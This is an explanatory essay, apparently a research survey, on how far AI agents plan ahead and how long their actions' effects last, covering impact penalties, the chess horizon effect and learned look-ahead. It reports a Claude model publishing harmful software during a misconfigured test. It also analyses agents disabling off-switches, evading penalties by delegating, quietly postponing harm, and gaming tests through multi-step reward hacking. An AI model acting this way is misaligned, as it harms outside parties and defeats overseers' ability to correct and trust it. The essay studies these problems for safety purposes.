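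An example in the textbook shows the effect of prediction length alone, because the controller always plans just one change to its input. It chooses that change so that the predicted output reaches its target J intervals later. Seborg and colleagues use five-minute intervals and try values of J from 3 to 8, which puts the target 15 to 40 minutes ahead. As J grows, the controller makes gentler changes and the output approaches its target more slowly, because the controller has more time to get there.

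In the terms used for AI agents, M is a decision-step horizon, and P times the interval length sets the objective horizon for each calculation. An engineer who reported only that the controller "plans one move ahead" would leave out P, the setting that determined how the controller behaved.

The controller also carries out only the first change in each plan. At the next interval, it takes new measurements and calculates a new plan. Over 20 intervals, it therefore makes 20 decisions, even if none of its plans contained more than four. The agent with the landmarks also makes many more decisions than any of its plans contains.

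### Tokens, turns, programs and sub-agents

A language-model agent has no obvious basic step. Each token it writes could count as an action, but it usually receives no new information about the outside world while writing. That information arrives after a *turn*, when the model has finished its message, the surrounding software has run any commands in it, and the results have come back. A turn is therefore the more natural unit for most questions about what an agent does in the world.

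The amount of work in a turn can vary widely. Suppose an agent has to follow a chain of twelve files, each containing the name of the next. It can request one file per turn, write a program that follows the whole chain, or hand the job to a second agent (a *sub-agent*). In the table, each file request takes 50 tokens, the handover takes 50, and the program takes 150. These figures exclude the final answer.

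| Method | Tokens written | Turns by the main agent | Turns by all agents | Files read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request per turn | 600 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One program | 150 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| A sub-agent that makes one request per turn | 650 | 1 | 13 | 12 |

The work is the same in every row. A planner that looks one turn ahead covers one file with the first method and all twelve with the others. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the agent's effective horizon would be 100 tokens, shorter than the program it has to write. Applying the same factor per turn would extend the horizon to 100 programs.

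*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) measures how much agents gain from writing programs. It gives a call-by-call record of two robot agents that solve the same task with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The first agent used ordinary tool calls, in which the model names a tool and waits for the result. It moved the robot one step per call to the model and finished on call 17. The second agent wrote short programs and finished on call 6, after using 156,000 tokens, compared with 816,000 for the first agent.

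The saving came from the second agent's programs, which combined moving, gripping and looking in a single call. When the first agent moved the arm, it made one move and then waited for new images. Both agents put several operations into some calls. From the third call to the sixth, the first agent used 17 tools and the second ran 19 operations, but 15 of the first agent's 17 were uses of one tool for locating things in camera images. This is one episode, so the factor of nearly three may not be typical.

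Average savings over many tasks are smaller. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gives coding agents commands that work on parts of a program instead of whole files. In one case, the agent needed 2 steps instead of 21 to find the code it had to change, but over all cases the number of calls to the model fell by at most 20.2%, with GPT-5-mini. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) cites a 30% reduction in turns when agents write code for tasks that need several tools. At savings of 20 to 30%, an agent can fit work that used to take about 125 to 143 turns into 100. This gain is far smaller than the factor of 1,000 in the nested example, partly because agents often need to see one result before they can sensibly choose the next action.

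*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* compares programs with ordinary tool calls on 309 tasks, using 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. The programs had no advantage in accuracy on short chains of actions, but they were 18.8 percentage points more accurate on chains of twelve or more. The paper attributes this gain to the extra turn that ordinary tool calls need for each action. So even developers who don't care about the number of turns have a reason to pack more into each one, because their agents then make fewer mistakes on long jobs.

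Savings in tokens are larger but harder to interpret. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), agents based on three models used 70 to 90% fewer tokens when they wrote programs than when they made tool calls through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Token totals often include everything a model reads, and with ordinary tool calls it may reread the whole conversation at every turn. A 90% cut in tokens therefore doesn't mean the agent made 90% fewer decisions.

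How many turns a program saves also depends on the job. A loop that renames 1,000 files replaces 1,000 separate commands with one turn, and the same loop can rename 100,000 files with no extra tokens. If nothing needs judgement while the program runs, only its running time limits how many steps it can replace.

Sub-agents don't have this restriction, because a language model can use judgement at every turn. Handing over a task works much like starting an option. The main agent chooses when to hand over, the sub-agent's behaviour is the inner policy, and the option ends when the sub-agent reports back. If the main agent just waits for the report, it makes no further decisions about how the task is done. If it reads progress messages and can stop the sub-agent, it is closer to the agent that reconsiders its route to each landmark, and every message gives it another decision to make.

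When agents can delegate, anyone setting a turn limit also has to specify whose turns it covers. Suppose each agent may take 50 turns, and the main agent uses each turn to start a sub-agent that can't delegate. Together they can take 2,550 turns. If each sub-agent could also use its 50 turns to start agents that can't delegate, the total would rise to 127,550, but the main agent would still make only 50 decisions.

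## How long the effects of one action last

A turn limit applies only while the agents are running, no matter whose turns it counts. After the last agent stops, the files it renamed keep their new names and the emails it sent are still in people's inboxes. To measure how long such effects last, we need a definition based on the difference between what happens and what would have happened otherwise, not on the agent's plans.

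The definition below is one workable choice among several. It builds on *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), in which Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein suggest describing the world by a large set of variables and comparing what one would expect of them with an AI switched on and with it off. Applied to a single action, the same idea gives the consequence horizon H:

H(a) = the last time t at which D(P(Xₜ | a), P(Xₜ | a₀)) > ε

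Here a is the action and a₀ is a reference action, such as doing nothing. X is the chosen set of variables, and P(Xₜ | a) is their probability distribution at time t if the agent takes action a. D is a distance between distributions, and ε is the threshold. The horizon is zero if the distance never exceeds ε, and infinite if the distance exceeds ε at arbitrarily late times.

An effect can fall below the threshold and later rise above it again, so the formula uses the last time the effect is above the threshold rather than the first time it is below. For example, a job that runs once a year changes almost nothing for months between runs.

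### What each choice changes

The choice of variables can make a trivial action look enormous. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of research on AI systems that change the world as little as possible, repeats Armstrong's example of an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the variables record only how much mass ends up somewhere else, killing every human would count as trivial by comparison. Designers therefore have to choose variables that people care about. Armstrong and Levinstein want billions of them, so that an AI can't make sweeping changes without disturbing many at once. Naiff and Goel suggest the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples.

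The reference action matters most when doing nothing is dangerous. Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot, but a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a bend will crash. Ordinary steering therefore has effects that last for years if the reference is doing nothing, but close to no time if the reference is what a careful driver would do.

The choice of distance determines how much rare disasters count. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down a warehouse worth $10 million. One common distance, *total variation*, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 0.001, so with a threshold of 1% the action has a consequence horizon of zero. A distance based on average losses would be $10,000.

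The formula also doesn't specify what the agent does next. If an agent opens a door and closes it a minute later, the door is open for a minute, but if we assume that the agent freezes after opening it, the door stays open until someone else closes it. The impact measures discussed below have to make some assumption about what the agent does after the action.

### One decision in three environments

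Suppose an agent decides once whether to add one unit to some quantity, then does nothing more. If it adds the unit, the environment multiplies this disturbance by a number L at each step, so the disturbance is Lᵗ after t steps. The threshold is 1% of the original unit.

With L = 0.9, the disturbance loses a tenth of its size at every step. It is at 1.08% of its original size after 43 steps and 0.97% after 44, so it falls below the threshold at step 44. With L = 1, it stays the same size. With L = 1.01, it grows by 1% per step, doubling about every 70 steps and reaching 100 times its original size after 463.

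The agent is the same in all three cases, yet its consequence horizon ranges from 43 steps to infinity, even if it is completely myopic (γ = 0). This is because the horizon depends on the environment as well as on the agent. People are part of that environment. If a maintenance crew repairs a tenth of the remaining damage every week, L is 0.9 per week. If the company dismisses the crew, L rises to 1, and the same action by the same agent has a permanent effect.

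The threshold matters a good deal when effects fade. At L = 0.9, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.1% moves the crossing from step 44 to step 66. When effects grow, the timing of the check matters more. At L = 1.01, a disturbance that starts at 0.1% of a unit passes 1% after 232 steps. An inspector who looked after 100 steps would find it at 0.27% and might reasonably call it negligible.

A growing disturbance can also offset discounting. If an agent's reward is proportional to the disturbance, the disturbance at step t contributes (γL)ᵗ to the agent's discounted total. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the total is 100. With L = 1.01, γL is 0.9999 and the total is 10,000, so growth of 1% per step almost cancels the discounting.

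### What happens and what anyone could predict

These calculations assume that nothing else disturbs the system. In the real world, small differences can grow into large, unforeseeable ones. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which might slightly alter the weather, which might in turn delay a conception by a few seconds. A child with different genes would then be born, and history would take a different course. If we compare what happens after an action with what would have happened without it, almost every action has an infinite consequence horizon.

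The definition avoids this by comparing probability distributions. Suppose someone cuts a deck of cards once before a dealer shuffles it thoroughly. The cut probably changes every hand for the rest of the evening, but it doesn't change the probability of any hand.

Suppose a random shock also hits the system at every step in the environments with different values of L, with a standard deviation of one unit, the size of the agent's push. If the shocks are the same whether or not the agent acts, the actual difference is still Lᵗ. But a forecaster doesn't know the shocks in advance and can only compare the average difference with the standard deviation of the forecast.

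| L | Difference in what actually happens | Average difference relative to the forecast's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Below 1% of a unit after 44 steps | Below 1% after 36 steps |
| 1 | Stays at one unit | Down to 1% after 10,000 steps |
| 1.01 | Doubles about every 70 steps | Settles at about 14% |

At L = 1, the action changes the quantity permanently, but eventually it is almost impossible to tell from the current level whether the agent acted. At L = 1.01, the action's effect grows as fast as the early shocks do, so it stays visible in the forecast. Weather differs from both cases because it varies within limits. Lifting a finger might determine whether it rains on a particular afternoon next year without changing anybody's forecast for that afternoon.

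Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that if an impact measure compares single courses of events in such a world, every action looks like a large intervention, and an agent with a strong penalty on impact will do nothing. A penalty weak enough to let the agent act may no longer prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities that average over outside disturbances, as the definition here does, but in 2021 they knew of no method that had put this into practice.

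Averaging requires choosing whose probabilities to use. A better forecaster can trace an action's effects further, and so will estimate a longer consequence horizon for the same action. Naiff and Goel warn that if the probabilities are the agent's own, the agent has a reason to adopt a model of the world in which its actions have little impact. An accident investigator, by contrast, wants to know what actually happened, even if it was unpredictable.

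### Effects that don't fade

Effects that outlast the agent's work by a long way tend to do so for one of four reasons.

Some effects of an action last because nobody can undo them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a grid world in which the shortest route to a goal pushes a box into a corner. The agent can't pull, so the box stays there. Irreversible changes aren't always bad, and the paper gives the example of breaking eggs, which is necessary to make an omelette.

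Some safeguards for language-model agents now focus on reversibility. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions POLAR, a system that blocks tool calls whose actions are hard to reverse. But an easily reversible change can last for years if nobody reverses it. For example, a guard that checks only for reversibility would allow an agent to create a scheduled job, because a single command can remove it.

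**They keep themselves going.** A fire or an invasive species spreads without further help from whoever started or introduced it. Such a process has L of 1 or more while its fuel lasts. Its duration depends on the fuel supply and on whether someone intervenes, neither of which has much to do with how long the first action took.

An action's effects can last longer when other people make commitments based on it. If an agent recommends a supplier and the company signs a five-year contract, that one recommendation affects the company for at least five years. Naiff and Goel warn that undoing an old change may do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on it.

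Advice can also spread beyond the person who asked for it. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that projects how a model's advice might spread through society over time. The researchers also wrote 100 scenarios in which a harmless-looking request leads to indirect harm, and report that their method improved models' performance on these by more than 20%. This is a proof of concept based on projected effects, so it doesn't show how long the effects of real advice last. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that using language models may cause lasting cognitive and emotional changes that don't show up in a short interaction, and call for researchers to measure these changes over long periods.

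The effects of one action can last after the agent stops if something else carries on the work. For example, an agent can start a second agent that keeps running after the first is stopped, or publish software that other people copy, so that the copies remain after the original is deleted.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a Claude model that published harmful software to a public registry during a test. The test was supposed to have no internet access, but someone had set it up incorrectly. The software was public for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems in that time, including one belonging to a security company that the model had no information about.

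The consequence horizon of this one publication depends on which variable is measured. For the software's availability to download, the horizon is about an hour, because the registry's security systems then removed it. For the condition of the outside systems, the effects last until the owners find and repair whatever the software did, which can take a long time. Anthropic found this incident, and two others that affected different organisations, only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in late July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by July 30 had noticed anything.

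The model's task was only to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic saw no evidence that the model was pursuing a goal of its own, so the case shows that an action can have effects far beyond a test without any long-term plan. Anthropic's assessment became less favourable in August, when its follow-up post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. These are the company's own accounts, and it has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

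### How impact measures handle delay

Some researchers have tried to make agents avoid unwanted effects by penalizing impact. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty for how much the world differs from a *baseline*, the state the world would otherwise be in. Delayed effects are difficult for this approach because the designer has to choose both the baseline and when to compare the world with it.

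If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent can end up undoing what it was rewarded for. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent keeps losing points. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which the researchers call *offsetting*.

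*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) removes the agent's incentive to undo its earlier changes by using a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent receives one penalty for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later.

But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt. Immediately afterwards, the vase is intact, as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Two steps later it breaks, but by then the baseline starts with the vase already on the belt, so the vase breaks in the baseline too and the agent is never penalized for it.

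In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues adopt the stepwise baseline and add *inaction rollouts*. After each action, the method simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting from the state the action led to and the other from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the method penalizes the action that put it on the belt.

The method compares the two futures at every later step and weights the comparison k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. The preferred measure, *relative reachability*, penalizes the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. The penalty for a permanent loss that starts k steps from now is γᵏ times the penalty for the same loss now. There is no fixed cutoff, but with γ = 0.99 an agent can reduce the penalty for the same damage by a factor of about 150 by delaying the damage 500 steps.

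### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure impact by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing. The method then scales the penalty and subtracts it from the agent's reward.

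The penalty can understate delayed effects because it is calculated as if the agent will go on to pursue each auxiliary goal "as well as possible". In one of the paper's examples, the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Disabling the switch on the first step is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points at the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used in their experiments. Doing nothing on the first step is worth γ/(1 − γ), or 249 points, because the agent could still disable the switch on the second. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1 point, although the real choice is between running indefinitely and shutting down.

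Rollouts fix this example too. Turner and colleagues simulate the agent doing nothing until time step 9 and then compare the two futures. By then the agent is still running in one future and has shut down in the other, so the penalty is large. In their grid-world test of this situation, the agent disabled the off-switch at ordinary penalty weights without rollouts, but not with them. Other rollout lengths also worked, as long as they covered the relevant events. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps, so the experiments don't test the method on longer delays.

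Krakovna and colleagues object that comparing the two futures at a single later step misses effects that occur after it. Q-values do extend past that step, because they include all the reward the agent could still earn from then on. But they are calculated as if the agent would act to protect whatever the auxiliary goal rewards. Suppose a vase will fall off its belt at step 12. At step 9, an agent that cared about vases could still save it, so the Q-value for that goal has dropped only slightly. The penalty is therefore small, even though the real agent doesn't care about vases and will let it fall.

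### What rollouts still miss

Rollouts that assume inaction can also penalize an agent for effects that will never happen. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent jumps but can't prepare to land in the simulation, so the jump looks worse than it is. They suggest simulating what the agent would do next, for example by following its current policy.

A related problem arises when an agent could prevent a delayed effect. Lindner and colleagues take an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper by Krakovna and others. An agent goes out shopping, and if it leaves the door of the house open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty with rollouts counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, so the agent has no incentive to close it. If the penalty counts every change, as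 attainable utility preservation does, closing the door could increase the penalty, because saving the vase is also a change.

The 2020 paper proposes allowing offsetting again but rewarding the agent for every state in which its task is complete, so that it has a reason to leave the finished work alone. Lindner and colleagues reply that a reward large enough to do this might also lead the agent to ignore harmful effects that follow the task. The reward also gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, since the agent keeps earning it after the task is complete.

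Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses its behaviour for the next τ steps as a unit and compares the result with doing nothing throughout. The agent then has a reason to close the door, provided it does so within those τ steps, and no reason to undo old changes that people have come to rely on. But the comparison leaves out any effect that appears after τ steps. A designer who wants to catch effects a year away needs a period of at least a year and a model that can predict that far ahead.

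Comparing an action with doing nothing can also miss a harm that doing nothing would have caused too. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent stopped steering, the car would crash and the coffee would spill, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving normally. A longer rollout doesn't help, because the coffee is spilled in both futures.

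More recent work has concentrated on how strong the penalty should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight while the system runs, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee doesn't limit how late those outcomes can appear, however, and the system can only learn from harms that have already been observed.

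An agent can avoid some impact penalties by delegating, and longer rollouts don't necessarily prevent this. Attainable utility and relative reachability both measure what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel, drawing on Armstrong's work, explain that an agent penalized for becoming more capable can create a second agent that becomes more capable instead, as long as the first doesn't control it. Persuading a person to act on its behalf could have the same effect. A measure based on the state of the world, like Armstrong and Levinstein's, avoids this problem because it counts changes no matter who makes them, but it still has to look far enough ahead to include the second agent's actions.

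## Short search with long foresight

An agent can take distant effects into account without a long search. A chess player who looks only one move ahead may still reject a move because it would leave her king exposed for the rest of the game. She relies on her judgement of the resulting position, and planning programs can do the same.

When a depth-limited agent searches n decisions ahead, it gives each possible sequence of actions a score with two parts, the rewards along the way and an estimate of what the final state is worth:

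Score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Here sₙ is the state after n decisions, and V is the agent's *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward obtainable from a state. Like the factory controller, the agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence before it searches again. If an action can have several results, the agent averages over them. If V is zero everywhere, nothing after the nth step can affect the choice, but with a good V, the choice can depend on outcomes long after that step.

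### Why one step can be enough

Let V*(s) be the highest total that any behaviour could earn from state s. The *Bellman equation* relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V*(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γV*(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and s′ is the state it leads to. The proof that one step is enough takes two lines:

1. A planner with an unlimited horizon takes the action that allows the highest total, and the highest total after action a is r(s, a) + γV*(s′).
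2. A one-step search with V = V* computes r(s, a) + γV*(s′) for each action and takes the highest, so it makes the same choice.

Searching deeper changes nothing, because substituting the equation into itself produces the n-step rule with the same best action.

Suppose an agent in state A owns a machine. It can sell the machine for 4 points, which leads to state C, where it never earns anything again. Or it can spend the step setting the machine up, which earns nothing now but leads to state B, where it earns 1 point per step forever. With γ = 0.9, B is worth 10 points and C is worth 0.

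| Search depth | Value function | Score for selling | Score for setting up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero everywhere | 4 | 0 | Sell |
| 6 | Zero everywhere | 4 | 3.7 | Sell |
| 7 | Zero everywhere | 4 | 4.2 | Set up |
| 1 | Accurate | 4 | 9 | Set up |

The agent has to search seven steps ahead to make the better choice without a value function, but only one step ahead with an accurate one. The value function doesn't have to be very accurate, because any estimate for B above about 4.4 points leads to the same choice.

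How far ahead the agent effectively looks therefore depends on what its value function estimates. If V covered only the next three steps, B would look worth 2.7 points and the agent would sell. Someone who inspected only the search code would find a depth of one in both cases. Like a ready-made option, a value function allows planning to be done in advance. Its estimates can come from the agent's own experience, from a stronger program or from a person who approves or rejects each action.

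### The horizon effect

In chess, the only reward comes at the end of the game. Unless the search reaches the end, the program's choice depends entirely on how it evaluates the positions where the search stops. The programs of the early 1970s searched about five *ply* (a ply is one move by one player) and then evaluated the resulting positions with a fixed formula that mainly counted pieces. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) described the errors that result from combining such a formula with a search that has to stop early, and named them the *horizon effect*.

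Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), describes a program that searches three ply and has a bishop that the opponent is about to trap. If the bishop retreats, an enemy pawn advances and traps it, and the search is just long enough to reveal the loss. The program then finds another line, in which it pushes a pawn to attack a knight, the opponent captures the pawn, and the bishop retreats. The search ends there. The program checks for captures before it evaluates the position, but no capture wins the bishop yet, so it counts the bishop as safe.

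The program has now given up a pawn and will lose the bishop anyway. On its next turn it may give up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

He also described a *positive* horizon effect, in which a program takes a gain too early because a larger gain lies outside its search. In one position, pushing a pawn immediately trades it for a knight. Two quiet bishop moves would have forced the pawn through to become a queen, but a three-ply search doesn't reach that far.

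A longer search only moves the problem. One early remedy searched two ply further along the line that the program was about to choose, which exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out but not one that takes two. Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" wasn't an adequate answer and that programs needed better evaluation at the end of the search. Many programs now follow up captures and checks before they stop searching, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists both methods as ways to reduce the effect. Still, ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* notes that it also affected more advanced chess computers.

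The same thing can happen outside chess. Suppose an agent looks one step ahead, has a value function of zero, and faces a loss of 10 points, which it can delay by one step by giving up 1 point. Within its search, delaying loses 1 point and accepting loses 10, so it delays, and it makes the same choice at every later step. After 100 steps it has given up 100 points and still faces the loss, which would have grown to 27 points if it increased by 1% per step. A planner with γ = 0.99 and an accurate value function would accept the loss at the start, because giving up 1 point per step forever has a discounted value of −100.

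A depth limit can therefore make an agent careless about late harm, or lead it to spend resources postponing harm it sees coming. A careless agent might install a scheduled job that will fill the disk long after its search ends. If the disk is already filling up, the agent might move old files elsewhere every night and never report that the server is running out of space. Postponement is harder for a supervisor to notice, because each night's records show that the agent dealt with the problem.

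Both problems are avoidable. Even with a three-ply search, the chess program would not have sacrificed its pawn if its evaluation had accounted for a trapped bishop.

### Chess without search

Berliner thought a master-level program would have to search deeply. In his experience, a player at that level needs to look 14 or more ply ahead at least once a game. Fifty years later, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a neural network to play strong chess without any explicit search, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024).

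The training data came from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. It spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves, or about 24 years of computing time in total. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then learned to predict Stockfish's estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters. To choose a move, the program uses the network to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate.

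The program's search is one decision deep, but Stockfish looked much further ahead to produce the training data. The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, in which it had to find every move of the solution. Memorising positions can't explain this result, because only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training.

In blitz, a fast form of chess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that ratings from the two groups aren't comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

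Search still helps when the evaluation is good but imperfect. In the same tournament, the engine Leela Chess Zero was rated 2418 when it used only its value network and 2858 when it also searched with 400 simulations per move. AlphaZero gained a similar amount, from 1992 to 2470. On this scale, a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91% against the weaker player.

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The researchers had converted every forced checkmate to a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five looked equally good. With no memory of its previous moves, the program could switch from one winning plan to another until it drew or even lost. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked virtually certain to win. A discount factor slightly below 1 would also have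 ranked the mate in three above the mate in five.

Networks that play without search have since improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) adapts the transformer to the geometry of the chessboard and trains it on games that Leela played against itself with search. The 191-million-parameter network was rated 2466 when it chose moves by estimating the value of every legal move, against 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network in the same tournament. A version that picks a move directly reached 2374 with less than a fiftieth of the older network's computation.

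The ranking of the older networks depends on the test. *CHSM8* (2026) measured them against Stockfish at reduced strength and rated the 136-million-parameter version at 2584 and the 270-million-parameter version at 2505.

### How much lookahead a problem needs

Ruoss and colleagues needed billions of estimates from a strong engine. In many simpler problems, an agent can get a good enough evaluation by acting at random. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied a simple algorithm that uses this method. At each step, it tries every sequence of k actions m times, acting at random after the sequence until the episode ends. It averages the total rewards for each sequence, then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

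They define a problem's *effective horizon* as

H = min over k of [k + log_A(mₖ)]

where A is the number of actions available at each step and mₖ is the number of random trials the algorithm needs for at least an even chance of finding the best behaviour. For example, if an agent has four possible actions and needs 64 trials after a one-step search, that search gives 1 + log₄ 64, or 4. Researchers use the same name for 1/(1 − γ), but that number describes how an agent weighs the future. Laidlaw and colleagues' number describes how hard it is to find the right action in a particular problem.

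A problem can have a small effective horizon even when its rewards arrive late. Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps, with one right and one wrong action at each step. In the first version, the agent earns 1 point at the end only if all 50 actions were right. If it gets the first action right and then acts at random, it succeeds about once in 560 trillion trials, so the effective horizon is about 50.

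In the second version, the agent earns a point for every correct action before its first mistake, but it still receives all its points at the end, after 50 steps, as in the first version. A correct first action now guarantees at least 1 point, and a wrong one guarantees 0. A single random trial after each action is therefore enough to show which is better, so the effective horizon is 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 deterministic problems from Atari games, other video games and small grid worlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could behave optimally by always taking the action that would earn the highest average reward if it played randomly afterwards. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, they calculated an effective horizon of at most 10.2. A one-step search is enough, and the rest of the 10.2 reflects the number of random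 trials needed, at most about 24,500 per action.

The effective horizon also predicted better than four earlier measures how quickly standard learning algorithms solved these problems. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) then added randomness by giving each action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous action. One-step choices based on random play still earned at least 95% of the best possible score in more than half the problems.

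So a limit on search depth may hardly restrict an agent, even in a problem with delayed rewards. But these results come from games that an agent can restart thousands of times. An agent running a company's server can't try random commands until the end of the year to learn which one to issue now. It would need a simulator or a value function learned elsewhere. Calculating the effective horizon exactly also requires a complete table of the problem's states, which nobody has for most real tasks.

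### Planning inside a single step

A program can also look ahead without using a search its designers wrote. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network that suggests moves in Leela. They switched off Leela's external search, so the network chose its move from one position in a single pass.

To find out what the network used, the researchers changed its internal activity on one square of the board at a time. One was the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the current move and the opponent's reply. Changing the activity there, partway through the network, reduced the probability of the correct current move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Changing most other squares had much smaller effects. The researchers also trained a *probe*, a small model that reads information from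 a network's internal activity, and it identified the player's best next move with 92% accuracy.

The researchers chose positions that were likely to require looking ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. The results show that the network looks ahead in some positions, but are weak evidence of how often it does so in ordinary games. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, depending on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned habits can override look-ahead, so the network may not play the move it finds.

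Language models also plan ahead, though formally they choose one token at a time. In 2025, Anthropic studied how its Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that, at the break between the lines, the model was already considering words that rhyme with "grab it". The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

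The researchers then changed the model's internal activity to test whether the planned word affected what it wrote. When they suppressed the activity associated with "rabbit", the model often ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too. When they added activity for "green", the model could end the line with "green", which didn't rhyme. The model had therefore chosen a likely ending before writing the line and used it to choose the words leading up to it.

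Anthropic's evidence came from a few examples in one model that outside researchers can't examine. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues ran simpler tests on 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed each model's activity at one point near the end of the first line to push the model towards a different rhyme. In one case, a model ended a line with "light" instead of "sing", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too.

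Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, even without the first line, because the remaining words in the second line already led toward it. The researchers found similar planning in answers to questions, where the choice between "a" and "an" depended on a noun the model hadn't yet written.

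The experiments show that a model can work towards a word several tokens away, even though it outputs only one token at a time. These plans cover only a line of verse or a brief answer, and the experiments give no evidence that the models have aims beyond the text they are writing.

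## Reward hacking over several steps

An agent that looks one step ahead can still account for consequences as distant as those its value function covers, so the source of the value estimates matters a lot. In MONA (*Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*), which Farquhar and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, an overseer provides these estimates. The method trains an agent only on the score for its current step, which includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later.

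Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two steps are needed and none would earn the reward alone. Suppose an agent has to write tests for a program and then the program itself. It could write ten trivial tests, then a useless program that passes them. The trivial tests earn nothing extra by themselves, and the useless program would fail proper tests. MONA doesn't help when a single action is enough, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates its answer highly.

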